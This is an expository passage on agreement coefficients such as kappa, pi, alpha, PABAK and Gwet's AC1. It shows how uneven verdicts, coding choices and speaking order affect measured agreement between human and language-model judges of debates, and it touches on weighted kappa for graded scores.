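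Shankar and Bangdiwala also give a cleaner pair of tables, both with a Po of 0.60 and a PI of 0.20. With cells of 40, 20, 20 and 20, BI is zero and kappa is 0.17. With cells of 40, 35, 5 and 20, BI is 0.30 and kappa is 0.24. Bias alone raises kappa, but by about half as much as in the first comparison.

At 90% agreement, bias has almost no effect on kappa. BI can't be larger than the share of debates on which the judges disagree, so it is at most 0.10 and its square is at most 0.01. PI can be as large as 0.90. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate the bias paradox with two further tables with 90% agreement. In the first, the judges have identical marginals and kappa is 0.44. In the second, their marginals differ by 10 points and kappa is 0.74. But PI also differs, from 0.80 in the first table to 0.50 in the second. Without any bias, the second kappa would still be 0.73, so prevalence accounts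 for nearly all of the difference between the two kappas.

The same limits determine the range of kappa possible at a given observed agreement (Po). Kappa can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.80 at 90% agreement, and from −0.25 to 0.31 at 60%.

### What pooled coefficients change

Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all use pooled marginals, which removes the bias paradox but leaves the prevalence paradox. With two judges, the pooled share for Opposition is (1 + PI)/2, so BI disappears from the formula:

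pi = (2Po − 1 − PI²) / (1 − PI²)

Alpha adds only its small-sample correction. The next table collects the examples, with the cells in the same order as before.

| Cells | Po | PI | BI | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 5, 5, 50 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| 88, 5, 5, 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| 45, 15, 25, 15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
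| 25, 35, 5, 35 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.259 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.171 |
| 40, 35, 5, 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.238 | 0.167 | 0.171 |

Pi and alpha stay the same between the last two rows, where only BI changes. They rise between the third and fourth rows only because the verdicts become more even. In the lopsided example, all three coefficients are close to 0.23, so switching from kappa to alpha would not help a researcher whose judges nearly always choose Opposition. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, also treats the paradoxes as a problem for both pi and kappa.

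For a panel giving win-or-lose verdicts, Fleiss' kappa follows the same formula as pi, with the lean of the pooled votes in place of PI. That lean is calculated from the vote totals, which were missing for the six-model jury in the previous section, so the range of possible values was wide. Differences between the judges' leanings don't affect Fleiss' Pe, but they do limit how high Po can be. The bias effect remains in the Cohen-type panel kappa, where those differences do affect Pe.

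### Agreement of 98% and a kappa of zero

An extreme case comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which tested whether language models change their moral verdicts on everyday dilemmas from Reddit when another model rewords the story. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories with a series of yes-or-no questions. The agreement figures below are for those checks, not for the moral verdicts.

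| Check | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | "Yes" from reviewer 1 | "Yes" from reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core conflict preserved | 100% | undefined | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Intended feature changed | 98% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 100% | 98% |
| Unintended changes | 75% | −0.04 | −0.07 | 19% | 8% |
| Text still coherent | 96% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 99% | 95% |
| Overall pass | 94% | −0.02 | −0.03 | 99% | 95% |

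Two reviewers judged whether the edit had changed the intended feature in each of 100 stories. Reviewer 1 answered "yes" every time and reviewer 2 answered "yes" 98 times, so they agreed on 98 stories and observed agreement (Po) is 0.98. Chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, which is also 0.98. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.98), or zero.

The same thing happens whenever one judge always picks the same side. If Judge A always chooses Opposition, the two judges agree in exactly the debates that Judge B gives to Opposition, which are a share p of the total. Po is p, and Pe is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is also p. Kappa is therefore zero whether p is 98%, 50% or 3%, and it is undefined only when p is 100%.

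Alpha behaves almost the same way in this situation. When one judge always gives the same verdict, alpha equals (1 − k)/(2N − k), where N is the number of debates and k is the number on which the other judge differs. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 100 stories and two differences, that is −1/198, which rounds to their reported −0.01. If the judges differ on only one debate, alpha is exactly zero. *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives an example in which two coders agree on three of four items, but alpha is 0.000 because one coder never used one of the categories.

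The alpha of 1.00 for "core conflict preserved" is only a convention, because alpha, like kappa, is undefined when ratings don't vary. Including it raises the average alpha that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report to 0.24. The published values give an average alpha of only 0.05 over the other four checks. Their average kappa, which leaves out the undefined case, is 0.07.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low values to the kappa paradox, which arises when agreement is high and base rates are extreme. That explanation fits some checks better than others. For unintended changes, counts calculated from the published percentages show that reviewer 1 flagged 19 stories and reviewer 2 flagged 8, but they flagged only one in common, when about 1.5 would be expected by chance. Their 75% agreement came almost entirely from stories that neither flagged, so the slightly negative kappa fairly describes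 how badly their flags matched.

The checks for coherence and for an overall pass show how little information a sample of 100 can contain. On both checks, reviewer 1 failed one story and reviewer 2 failed five, so the marginals are the same. The difference in kappa depends only on whether reviewer 2 also failed the one story that reviewer 1 failed. Kappa is 0.32 for coherence, where reviewer 2 did, and −0.02 for the overall pass, where reviewer 2 did not.

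### Is kappa defective or correct?

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing complaints since 2013 about the paradoxes that kappa and alpha regularly produce. The case that kappa is defective is easiest to see when the judges' skill is fixed. Suppose one side has the stronger case in every debate, and each of two judges independently recognises it 95% of the time, whichever side it is. They will agree in 90.5% of debates regardless of how often Opposition has the stronger case. Their kappa is 0.81 if Opposition is stronger in half the debates, but it falls to 0.61 if Opposition is stronger in 90% and to 0.14 if Opposition is stronger in 99%, even though the judges are just as accurate. A researcher who compared kappas from two sets of motions could therefore mistake a difference between the motions for a difference between the judges. Gwet (2002),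 in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, notes that several authors want researchers to assess prevalence (here, how often Opposition has the stronger case) before they compare reliability studies.

In real data from Zec and colleagues, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the answers were "individual", and one evaluator never answered "community". Agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042. Zec and colleagues argue that kappa wrongly makes the evaluators look unreliable.

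The reported 84.2% appears to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57). Pairwise agreement, calculated from the same counts, was 89.5%, which makes the contrast with kappa even greater. However, the reported 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −1 to 1, so it is a poor basis for calling the evaluators either reliable or unreliable.

The opposing view is that a kappa near zero is the right result for such data, because nearly uniform verdicts give almost no evidence that judges can tell cases apart. Krippendorff associates an alpha of zero with observers who cannot distinguish among the cases or who assign values at random. If a careful judge chose Opposition in 98% of debates, a judge who always voted for Opposition without reading would agree with the careful judge 98% of the time, so their agreement would not show whether a judge read carefully or voted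 out of habit. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* cites Werner Vach's argument that kappa depends on the marginals because it is meant to measure agreement beyond chance, and that this dependence is no reason to discard it.

Even the example of the judges with 95% accuracy gives this view some support. When Opposition has the stronger case in 99% of debates, about 84% of each judge's Proposition verdicts are mistakes, because the judge wrongly gives Proposition 5% of the debates that Opposition should win, and these outnumber the few that Proposition should win. The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the verdicts, although that weakness comes from the judges and the motions together.

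Judges with a kappa of zero may still be able to distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Reviewer 1 in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study may have answered "yes" every time because nearly every edit had worked. If more edits had failed, the same reviewer might have caught every failure.

Much of the dispute comes from using one number to answer two questions. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* calls percentage agreement an absolute measure of agreement and kappa a relative measure of reliability. Percentage agreement shows how often a second judge would overturn a verdict, which is 10% of debates in the lopsided example. But 90% agreement is misleadingly high for someone who wants to use the verdicts to separate motions that Proposition can win from those it can't, because that depends on whether the judges' verdicts vary together.

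Neither number shows why the verdicts are uneven. Zec and colleagues distinguish between a category that really is common and one that raters overuse. In their data, most trials did randomize individuals, but they thought the evaluators had put too many trials in that category because they lacked the expertise to recognise rarer designs. They could judge this because someone can look up a trial's design. When debates have no answer key, 93% of verdicts for Opposition could mean that the motions were weak or that both judges lean towards Opposition, and Po, PI, BI and kappa would be the same in either case.

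## Does it matter whether verdicts are coded by side, debater or speaking order?

Uneven verdicts can lower kappa, but the imbalance may disappear when they are coded differently. Suppose Opposition wins a debate in which model X argued for Opposition and spoke second. A researcher can record this as a win for Opposition, for model X or for the second speaker. The choice doesn't affect whether two judges agreed on the debate, so observed agreement (Po) stays the same. But it can change how often each judge picks each category, since a judge who nearly always picks Opposition may pick model X only half the time. This changes the agreement expected by chance (Pe) and therefore kappa.

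### How a shared lean passes for agreement

Suppose two judges ignore the arguments, and each independently chooses Opposition in 90% of debates. They judge 200 debates between models X and Y, with sides assigned at random so that each model argues for Opposition in 100. These are the results to expect:

| Coded by | Both judges choose | Both judges choose | Judges split | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
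| Side | Opposition: 162 | Proposition: 2 | 36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Debater | Model X: 82 | Model Y: 82 | 36 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Model X wins both votes in 81 of the 100 debates where it argues for Opposition, and in 1 of the 100 where it argues for Proposition. Model Y has the same record, so each judge picks each model half the time and Pe falls to 0.50. The resulting kappa of 0.64 makes the judges appear to largely agree about which model debated better, although neither paid attention to the debating.

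Random assignment of sides stops the judges' shared lean towards one side from raising either model's win rate, but the lean can still raise agreement. In each debate, both judges favour whichever model is on the side they prefer.

When two judges ignore the arguments, kappa coded by debater is the product of their leans, where a judge's lean is Opposition's share of that judge's verdicts minus Proposition's. Mild leans therefore have little effect on kappa. If both judges choose Opposition 60% of the time, kappa is only 0.04, but it rises to 0.16 at 70% and 0.36 at 80%. Judges with strong leans in opposite directions would have a negative kappa. Real panels may well share a lean. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), Opposition won 71.7% of the debates judged by a six-judge jury, even though a balanced schedule decided which model argued which side.

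Coding by side can inflate kappa when judges share a preference for one debater. If both judges liked model X's writing style and chose it 90% of the time whatever it argued, kappa would be 0 coded by debater and 0.64 coded by side. This is because kappa corrects only for judges' preferences among the categories used in the coding. If Opposition always speaks last, coding by side and coding by speaking order are equivalent, and it is impossible to tell from the verdicts whether judges favour a side or a speaking position.

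Researchers should therefore code verdicts to match their claim, by side when studying which policy wins and by debater when studying which model debates better. When coding by debater, they can guard against a side lean by calculating kappa separately for the debates in which X argued for Opposition and those in which Y did. In the example above, both values are zero.

In tournaments with many debaters, coding verdicts by debater name can also inflate kappa. If ten models debate equally often and win equally often, treating their names as ten categories gives a Pe of 0.10. But each debate has only two possible winners, so judges who toss coins agree half the time, and their kappa is 0.44.

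### When the labels are arbitrary

The debates in some sets have no sides in common. One debate might be about whether a city should build a tram or a bus line, and the next about whether a museum should keep or return a statue. The researcher can call the answers A and B, but answer A in one debate has nothing to do with answer A in another.

Kappa still depends on these labels, even when the judging is identical. Suppose two judges agree on eight debates out of ten. If the labels make all eight shared verdicts A, and each judge chose A in one of the other two debates, kappa is −0.11. If different labels make the shared verdicts four As and four Bs, and one judge chose A in both of the other debates, kappa is 0.62.

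Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for multiple-choice tests in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They argue that options "a" and "b" are not real categories because anyone can reorder them, so the marginals used to calculate kappa do not exist.

One solution is to enter every debate twice, once with each labelling. Both judges then choose A exactly half the time, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa becomes

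(Po − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 2Po − 1

For the judges who agree on eight debates out of ten, fixing chance agreement at one half gives a coefficient of 0.60, however the researcher assigned the labels. PABAK has the same formula, but here it is used because the labels carry no meaning. Assigning labels at random gives roughly the same value if there are many debates, but the value can differ noticeably in a small study.

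However, 2Po − 1 does not correct for a shared lean. It is 0.64 for the two judges who ignored the arguments. If the answers do have something in common, such as which one the judge reads first, the researcher should also code the verdicts by that feature.

A tie is still a tie when the labels change places, so the share of ties does not depend on how the labels are assigned. If a share t of verdicts are ties and the rest divide evenly between the labels, Pe is t² + (1 − t)²/2. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examined a machine translation contest in which people compared pairs of translations. The organisers had assumed that the three outcomes, a win for either translation or a tie, were equally likely, which makes Pe 0.333. But 16.8% of the comparisons were ties, and Bojar and colleagues calculated a Pe of 0.374, which matches the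 formula. This lowered the corrected agreement from 0.487 to 0.454.

Goel and colleagues instead based chance agreement on each model's accuracy. With two possible answers and no stated probabilities, their measure equals Cohen's kappa for verdicts coded as right or wrong. It measures whether two judges make the same mistakes more often than expected from their accuracy. It requires an answer key, so it can't be used for moral debates.

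### Speaking order in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a strong lean towards the first speaker. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns, each retelling the facts, making an accusation and giving a rebuttal. Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a persuasive tactic, such as jargon, fallacies or extra length, for a total of 68 debates.

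The 369 people in the analysis each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The difference by speaking order was larger, as people were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% (of 32 people) and 32% (of 40).

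In the plain debates, about 51% of verdicts were correct, which is close to chance, but 71% of people chose the first speaker. This lean shows up when the verdicts are coded by speaking order rather than as right or wrong. Two judges who had that lean and ignored everything else would have a kappa of about 0.17 in any coding that was balanced over speaking order.

Speaking order may not be the cause, though. The correct side, which accused the culprit, spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The gap would therefore also appear if the first two stories were easier, although Liu and colleagues say that balancing the order across stories lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding. Among the people who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the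 others. With only four stories, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the order and how much from the plots.

Six language models also judged all 68 debates and showed the reverse pattern. Their accuracy, calculated from the published verdicts, was 43% when the correct side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second. The models may favour the second speaker, or different stories may have been easier for them.

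The models' verdicts also show how much the coding can matter in real data. In the 64 debates with a persuasive tactic, 62% of model pairs agreed. The values in this table were calculated from the published verdicts.

| Coded by | More common verdict | Pe | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Second speaker, 60% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Correctness | Real culprit, 53% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Use of the tactic | Side using the tactic, 75% | 0.63 | −0.02 |

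The first two codings suggest modest agreement about the cases. The third suggests that the models agreed no more often than judges who gave the side using the tactic three-quarters of their votes regardless of anything else in the debate. That side's share is high partly because Liu and colleagues kept a version only if, compared with the plain debate, at least one of these same six models switched to the side using the tactic and none switched away from it.

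### What swapping can separate

A side-swapped repeat runs the same motion again with the same two models, each arguing the other's previous side. The judge's verdicts followed the debater if model X wins both debates, and the side if Opposition wins both.

The two judges who choose Opposition 90% of the time would agree about the better model in 82% of debates. But if the models swapped sides and debated again, each judge would pick the same model both times in only 18% of pairs. Swapping sides therefore reveals a lean that would be missed by comparing two judges who share it. Each pair of debates can also be combined into one verdict, which is a win if the same model won both debates and a split otherwise. The two judges' kappa is then zero.

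Side-swapping can't show why a judge's verdicts follow the side. Opposition may win both debates because the judge leans towards Opposition or because the motion is hard to defend. To tell these apart, the researcher could reverse the motion, for example from banning a drug to keeping it legal, so that Opposition argues for Proposition's original position. A judge who still chooses Opposition probably leans towards that side.

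The effect of speaking order is easier to isolate in some debate formats than in others. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, the judge read the same speeches in both orders, so any change in the verdict must come from the order or from the judge's inconsistency. Each pair of models also swapped sides.

The speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped, because the second speaker replies to the first and the judge would read a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts. Carro and colleagues, who found an advantage for the second speaker in this format, instead alternated which model opened the debate. But that produces new speeches, so a different verdict could be due to the order or to different arguments. The models also chose which stance to defend. When they chose opposite stances, each model kept its stance in the rerun, so those debates were never repeated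 with the sides swapped.

When language models compare written answers outside debate, their verdicts can depend heavily on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a Qwen model and 76% for a Llama model.

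Norman and colleagues define the position flip rate as the share of verdicts that change after a swap. The rate alone doesn't show whether a judge favours one position, since a judge who tossed a coin would flip half the time. The direction of the flips is more informative. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of article summaries in which the judge's choice had changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the split was 68 to 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the detective debates, where it chose the second speaker in 50 of 68.

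The coin-toss benchmark of one half applies only if the judge has to pick a winner. As *mimeo* (2026) points out, if ties are allowed, the consistency expected by chance depends on how often the judge calls wins, losses and ties.

At least one judging system is less sensitive. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), teams of GPT-4o agents debated whether news items were real or fake, and a panel of GPT-4o judges scored the two sides. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, and renaming Affirmative and Negative as "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9. Some of those changes may have been random, because the debaters' settings allowed some randomness and rerunning the debates unchanged could also have changed a few verdicts. The questions were factual, though, and judges may rely more on order or side when the facts don't settle the matter.

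## Do PABAK and Gwet's AC1 solve the problem?

Kappa falls when one side wins most debates, because chance agreement (Pe) rises with the imbalance. PABAK and Gwet's AC1 are the best-known alternatives that estimate Pe differently, and both give much higher values than kappa when verdicts are lopsided. Whether the higher values are better depends on why the verdicts are lopsided, which can't be determined from either formula.

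### PABAK and Bennett's S

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, in 1993. It is the kappa of a table in which the two kinds of agreement are equally common, and so are the two kinds of disagreement. Evening out the earlier lopsided table, with its 88 agreements on Opposition and 2 on Proposition, gives 45 on each side and raises kappa from 0.23 to 0.80. Pe is always one half after this adjustment, which is why PABAK equals 2Po − 1. With K possible verdicts, Pe becomes 1/K and the formula is

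(Po − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published this version in 1954 under the name S. It is also named after Brennan and Prediger, who argued for it in 1981, and Gwet calls it the G-index. In 1955, Scott criticized S over unused categories.

For a given number of possible verdicts, PABAK depends only on observed agreement (Po). With two verdicts, 90% agreement always gives a PABAK of 0.80, however the judges divide their votes. The formula corrects only for the agreement that fair coin flips would produce and doesn't adjust for the judges' leanings, despite its name.

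### How AC1 estimates guessing

Gwet argued in 2008 that kappa and pi overestimate chance agreement because they treat every verdict as a possible guess. Judges who are sure about most cases guess only on the hard ones, so they can agree by luck only when at least one is guessing. Chance agreement (Pe) is then the probability that at least one judge guesses, multiplied by the probability that they agree when that happens.

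Gwet assumed that a judge who guesses is equally likely to choose either verdict, while conceding that guesses may not always split evenly. Under that assumption, two judges agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing.

Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet inferred it from how evenly they use the verdicts. Constant coin-tossing would split the verdicts 50–50, whereas judges who give 95% of their verdicts to one side can't be tossing coins very often. If q is Opposition's share of all the verdicts, the variance of a single verdict is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. Dividing by that maximum gives 4q(1 − q), which is 0 when every verdict is the same and 1 when the sides are level. Gwet used this ratio as the probability of guessing, so

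Pe = 4q(1 − q) × 1/2 = 2q(1 − q)

and AC1 is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), as usual. In the lopsided example, q is 0.93, Pe is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89.

In terms of the prevalence index (PI), the formula is

AC1 = (2Po − 1 + PI²) / (1 + PI²)

This is the earlier formula for Scott's pi with the sign of PI² reversed, and both reduce to PABAK when PI is zero. Unless the judges agree on everything, uneven verdicts therefore lower pi below PABAK and raise AC1 above it. Like pi, PABAK and AC1 do not include the bias index, so they avoid the bias paradox.

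The six-model jury that agreed in 70% of pairs shows the effect on a panel. Opposition's share of the votes was not published, but its possible values put Fleiss' kappa between 0.20 and 0.40 and AC1 between 0.40 and 0.52. The most lopsided split in that range gives the lowest kappa and the highest AC1. PABAK is 0.40 whatever the share.

For K possible verdicts, AC1's Pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over the verdicts, divided by K − 1, where p is each verdict's pooled share. This makes AC1 even more sensitive than S to unused categories. When two judges agree on 90% of debates and use both sides equally, adding a tie option that neither picks raises AC1 from 0.80 to 0.87, compared with 0.85 for S. AC2, a weighted version of AC1, is for graded scores.

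### The case for AC1

PABAK and AC1 vary much less than kappa when the judges' skill is fixed. The table adds both to the earlier example of two judges who each recognise the stronger case 95% of the time.

| Debates in which Opposition has the stronger case | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

PABAK stays constant only because the judges are equally accurate for both sides. If they recognised strong Proposition cases 70% of the time, PABAK would be 0.49 for an evenly balanced set of debates and 0.75 for a set in which Opposition had the stronger case in 90% of debates. Gwet acknowledges that agreement coefficients inevitably depend on prevalence when raters are better at recognising one category than the other. Judges who lean towards one side are likely to be better at recognising that side's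 strong cases.

Gwet also used simulations to compare the coefficients with a "true" reliability. To calculate it, Gwet removed every agreement in which at least one rater guessed, then took the share of the remaining cases on which the raters agreed. In samples where 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time, AC1 was on average within 1% of the true reliability, while kappa was 32% to 39% too low. When one rater guessed 20% of the time, AC1 was about 2% too low and kappa was almost 60% too low.

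In an influential medical study co-authored by Gwet, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), four pairs of raters decided whether psychiatric patients had each of 12 personality disorders. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.75 to 1.00. The paper concludes that AC1 is superior, partly because clinicians may lose confidence in a diagnosis if its reliability looks poor.

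The four kappas of zero come from very small tables, though. In each, the raters saw 8 or 10 patients, disagreed about one, and agreed that the others did not have the disorder. AC1 was 0.86 or 0.89 in these tables, even though the raters never both diagnosed the disorder in the same patient. In ten other tables, neither rater diagnosed anyone. Kappa is undefined there, but Wongpakaran and colleagues recorded it as 1.00. One extra diagnosis by one rater would have changed it from 1.00 to 0. Tables this small can't show whether either coefficient describes the raters well.

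AC1 has nevertheless become popular. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, counted 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. Researchers who study language-model judges also use it. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses it to compare model judges with a panel of physicians. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses it as the main coefficient for comparing a model judge with people, and reports Fleiss' kappa only for completeness.

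The usual reason is that the labels are uneven. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, compared models' and people's judgments of whether search results were relevant. In their two datasets, 73% and 85% of the results were not. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. Its validation sets are uneven by design, with most examples in each expected to have the same label. AC1 is easier to defend there than in most debate studies because the researchers know where the imbalance comes from.

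### Two judges who ignore the arguments

The previous section described two judges who ignore the arguments and independently choose Opposition in 90% of debates. Only the kappa and AC1 values in the last row below are published figures, and they come from an example by Vach and Gerke.

| Example | Po | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who ignore the arguments, coded by side | 0.82 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
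| The same verdicts, coded by debater | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Judges who each choose Opposition 90% of the time and agree as rarely as possible | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 is 0.78 for judges whose verdicts don't depend on the debates. If they chose Opposition 95% of the time, AC1 would rise to about 0.90.

Gwet's reasoning fails here because these judges don't guess by tossing fair coins. With a 90–10 split, the estimated probability of guessing is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 36%, which makes the estimated chance agreement 18%. But both judges ignored the arguments in every debate, so all of their agreement was due to chance.

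However, careful judges could produce the same verdicts. Suppose that Opposition has the stronger case in all 100 debates, and that each judge recognises this in 80% of them and tosses a fair coin in the rest. Each judge then chooses Opposition 90% of the time, and the two are expected to agree on Opposition in 81 debates, agree on Proposition in 1 and split on 18. At least one judge was guessing in 18 of their 82 agreements. Removing those 18 agreements leaves 82 debates, and the judges agree on 64 of them, or 78%. This matches AC1, so AC1 is exactly right by Gwet's standard.

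Kappa is zero for the careful judges too, because Proposition never had the stronger case. AC1 is high for both pairs, although only the careful pair deserves a high score. A researcher can't tell from the verdicts alone which pair produced them.

Vach and Gerke's main objection to AC1 is based on its formula. If two judges vote independently and each chooses Opposition with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Gwet uses this expected disagreement as the chance-agreement term, so AC1 rises as verdicts become more uneven. Vach and Gerke call this counterintuitive, while Mohtadi and Demartini describe it as a strength, saying that a baseline set on disagreement makes AC1 more stable. Two judges who each choose Opposition in 90% of debates must agree in at least 80% of them, and AC1 is 0.76 even at that minimum.

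They also reject Gwet's argument that AC1 is less biased than kappa. In his simulation, Gwet measured bias against a "true" reliability defined within the same model of guessing he used to derive AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer than kappa. The simulation shows that AC1 works when that model holds, but it doesn't test whether the model fits real judges.

Gwet's 2008 article says that kappa and pi calculate chance agreement as if every rating could be a guess, which is implausible for competent raters who agree on nearly every case. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* similarly argues that the most popular indices assume deliberate and maximal guessing, while typical raters guess reluctantly. This is a good reason to doubt kappa's estimate of chance, but it doesn't establish that reluctant guesses split evenly. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a counterexample,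 since it nearly always picked the second summary when its choice depended on the order. Two judges who shared this default would agree on nearly all the hard cases, whereas Gwet's model predicts agreement on only half of them.

Zec and colleagues note that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify entirely at random. This limit helps AC1 avoid the prevalence paradox, but it also means the formula can't produce a chance agreement of 82%, even when that is the correct value.

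Shankar and Bangdiwala instead recommend the B-statistic, which is the sum of the squared agreement cells divided by the sum of the products of the matching marginals. It doesn't solve this problem either, because B would be 0.80 for the two judges who ignored the arguments and is 0.25 even for two fair coins.

### When annotators agree no more than weighted coins

A similar pattern appeared in a real annotation task that was not a debate. In *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), three annotators ranked a language model's answers to each of 130 questions by how manipulative they were. For each question, one answer came from a neutral prompt and another from a prompt designed to provoke manipulation.

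Annotators ranked the provoked answer as more manipulative than the neutral one in 72% of ratings. Pairs of annotators agreed 59% of the time, and annotators choosing at random at the same 72% rate would have agreed 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Krippendorff's alpha was therefore near zero. PABAK would be 0.18 and AC1 about 0.31, calculated from the published figures.

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the low alpha largely to the uneven verdicts. But the more common verdict's share was only 72%, and with that share, annotators who agreed 90% of the time would have had an alpha of about 0.75. The agreement itself was low, only nine points above the 50% expected from fair coin flips, and an AC1 of 0.31 would make it look better than it was.

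The annotators' votes were still useful in aggregate. Annotators tended to choose the provoked answer as more manipulative, as expected, and the researchers could check this because they knew which prompt produced each answer. A simulation in which annotators chose the provoked answer at the observed rate, regardless of the question, reproduced the majority votes. The 72% therefore shows that the provoked answers were more manipulative overall, but not that annotators agreed on which ones were. The majority votes matched a model judge's choices on 84% of questions without ties, compared with 77% expected by chance, which is some evidence of agreement on individual questions.

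### Reporting the marginals

PABAK, like Po, shows how often a second judge would give the same verdict, whereas kappa, pi and alpha show whether the verdicts vary together. AC1 estimates how often judges agree other than by lucky guesses, assuming they guess only when unsure and split their guesses evenly.

An AC1 published without the marginals is hard to interpret. The judges who ignored the arguments had an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of zero. Two judges who agreed on 89% of debates and divided their verdicts equally between the sides would have the same AC1, but their kappa would also be 0.78.

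Readers can compare the coefficients themselves when a paper publishes its marginals. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed 77.7% of the time on a yes-or-no check, with 77.6% of the labels in one category. It gives an AC1 of 0.656 and calls the reliability "substantial". The same two percentages give a PABAK of about 0.55 and a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36.

When a paper gives only Po and AC1 for two raters and two verdicts, a reader can still calculate pi. AC1's chance term is (Po − AC1) / (1 − AC1), and pi is 1 − (1 − Po) / (chance term). *AnyGroundBench* (2026), for example, reports human checks of the labels on a set of videos. For the surgery videos, agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, which the paper describes as substantial. These figures imply a pi of about 0.23, or between 0.10 and 0.33 after allowing for rounding.

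The word "substantial" comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. Vach and Gerke object to applying that scale to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa for the same data. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) raise the same objection in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. With two judges and two possible verdicts, publishing the four cell counts avoids having to choose one coefficient, because readers can then calculate any of them.

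## How is agreement measured when judges give graded scores?

Many studies ask judges for a score instead of a winner, such as 1 to 5 for how convincing Proposition was. Ordinary kappa, also called nominal kappa, counts only exact matches, so it treats scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook on rater agreement, warns that this can greatly understate agreement when the categories have an order. Researchers usually address this by giving partial credit for scores that are close, but the result then depends on how much credit they give.

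### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let researchers assign a weight to every combination of two scores, usually from 1 for full agreement to 0 for complete disagreement. Two sets of weights are standard. If the judges give scores i and j on a scale with K possible scores, the weights are

linear: 1 − |i − j| / (K − 1)

quadratic: 1 − (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

On a five-point scale, judges who differ by one point get 0.75 of full credit under linear weights and 0.94 under quadratic weights. A two-point difference gets 0.50 under linear weights and 0.75 under quadratic weights, and a four-point difference gets no credit under either.

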